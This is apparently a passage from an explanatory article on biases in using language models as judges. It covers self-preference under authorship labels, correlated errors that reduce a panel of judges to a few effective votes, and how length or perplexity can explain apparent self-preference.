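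The two studies used different labels. In one, the label was "your own selection," which directly identifies the work as the judge's own. In the other, it was "from Claude," a brand name that may carry a reputation whether or not the judge is a Claude model.

People also respond to names. Popov cites a 2022 experiment by Huber and colleagues in which referees found the same paper more novel, relevant and clearly written when it carried a Nobel laureate's name. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers CVs under different names, and some names drew more replies. Sensitivity to an author's name is therefore an old bias, related to the halo effect. Nobody showed the labelled texts to people in the two AI studies, so we can't tell from those studies whether models are more sensitive than people.

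False labels of authorship have no close parallel in surveys, because people usually remember whether they wrote something, while a model judge must rely on the label. When a developer asks a model to criticise and revise "your previous answer", that wording alone may lead it to rate the text more highly.

### Many judges, few independent opinions

Collecting more labels cancels out raters' individual biases but not a bias they share. If the 6,400 annotators behind the NVIDIA data contributed equally and had independent biases, the bias of their average would typically be one eightieth as large as a single annotator's. Collecting a million labels from one model does not reduce that model's bias at all.

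Using several models as judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Wedgwood and colleagues' three judges agreed with one another about 82% of the time but with the human labels only about 70% of the time. If their departures from the human labels had been independent, two judges would have agreed on 58% of pairs (0.7² + 0.3²). The observed 82% implies that when one judge departed from the human label, another did so about 70% of the time.

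A judge that disagrees with a human label is not always wrong. The researchers had removed questions with objectively correct answers, and an individual's choice between two responses may be partly random. The judges could all have recognised the better response when the person had not. A stronger test would need a more reliable standard than one person's choice.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used items that 100 people had each labelled, and took the majority's answer as correct. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. Kohli then applied a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for survey sampling:

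effective votes = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where *k* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview several members of one household, who tell them less than the same number of strangers would. With nine judges, the formula gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 effective votes. Even an unlimited number of judges would provide only 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

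As a simplified example of the effect on accuracy, suppose each judge is right 70% of the time. The judges all give the same verdict on 39% of items and err independently on the rest, so their errors correlate at 0.39.

| Judges | Effective votes | Majority correct | Majority correct if all errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 1.7 | 75% | 78% |
| 9 | 2.2 | 82% | 90% |
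| 99 | 2.5 | 88% | Almost 100% |

The majority vote of Kohli's nine judges was correct on 72.0% of items, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%. If the judges' errors had been independent, the majority would have been correct on about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Choosing one judge from each model family did not help, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made the judges' errors more correlated.

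Some of these errors may occur because the models apply the label "contradiction" more broadly than people do. It was the correct answer for only 16.5% of items, but wrongly choosing it accounted for half of the cases in which all nine judges were wrong.

People's errors are also correlated, but less than the models' errors are. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, depending on the dataset. By the same formula, this implies correlations of about 0.08 to 0.17, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the models. Part of the difference may arise because individual people make more careless mistakes. These make each label less accurate, but they are easier to average out because they are largely independent.

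Stronger judges do not necessarily make more independent errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs. The three were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so their combined votes were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones.

Wrong reference answers could account for some of the correlation between judges' errors, because good judges will all disagree with them. If 2% of the reference answers were wrong and each judge independently erred on 6% of pairs, the judges' apparent errors would correlate at about 0.21. Wrong reference answers matter more for accurate judges because they make up a larger share of those judges' recorded errors.

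Adding weaker judges can make a panel's errors more independent without making its verdicts more accurate. A mixed panel of eleven strong and weak judges had 3.8 effective votes, but its majority was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges alone. The number of effective votes measures how much the judges' errors overlap, not how many errors they make.

Counting correlated votes as independent also makes results look more certain than they are. In one of Hossain and colleagues' examples, ten judges cast 1,000 votes on 100 pairs. The z-score was 2.03 when every vote was treated as a separate observation, just above the usual significance threshold of 1.96, but 1.52 when each pair was treated as one observation. On one type of task, the choice of method changed the conclusion in 28% of simulated comparisons. An evaluator can avoid this by averaging the judges'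 votes on each pair before testing for significance.

### Old biases in another form

A bias that looks new may come from a familiar one. If so, it should disappear when the researcher holds constant the feature that triggers the familiar bias, and judges with more of the familiar bias should also show more of the seemingly new one.

In PRIMEAPE's results, length bias alone could explain much of why OpenAI's judges appear to favour or disfavour OpenAI's models. Relative to people, GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses more than any other judge did. Its own responses were the longest on average in all six languages other than English, and it favoured them by 10.0 points. GPT-4's English responses were the shortest on average, and GPT-4o-mini disfavoured them by 7.0 points. GPT-5 favoured long English responses less than people did, and it favoured GPT-4's short ones by 11.0 points. Length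 bias does not explain why Claude Sonnet 4, which favoured longer responses, also favoured those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 7.6 points, even though they were among the shortest. Repeating the analysis on pairs of nearly equal length would show how much self-preference remains.

Regression can test an explanation when researchers can't hold a feature constant. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) used it in *Fairness or Fluency?* to study why judges favour English answers over answers in other languages. The judges might prefer text that they find predictable, which researchers measure as low perplexity. The researchers first predicted a judge's preference from the difference in perplexity alone, then added the language of the answers. If perplexity explained the whole bias, adding language would not have improved the prediction. It improved the prediction considerably for Yoruba and only a little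 for Chinese, so perplexity doesn't seem to explain most of the bias against Yoruba. However, the researchers could measure perplexity only roughly, so some of its effect may look like an effect of language.

A judge may also favour its own answers because it agrees with them, rather than because it wrote them. Żatuchin raises this possibility about an experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which models answering questions relied more on passages they had written than on other models' passages. To test this, a researcher could pair a judge's own answer with another model's answer that reaches the same conclusion. If the judge no longer favours its own, it was rewarding agreement, but if it still does, the researcher would next have to match the answers for length and style.
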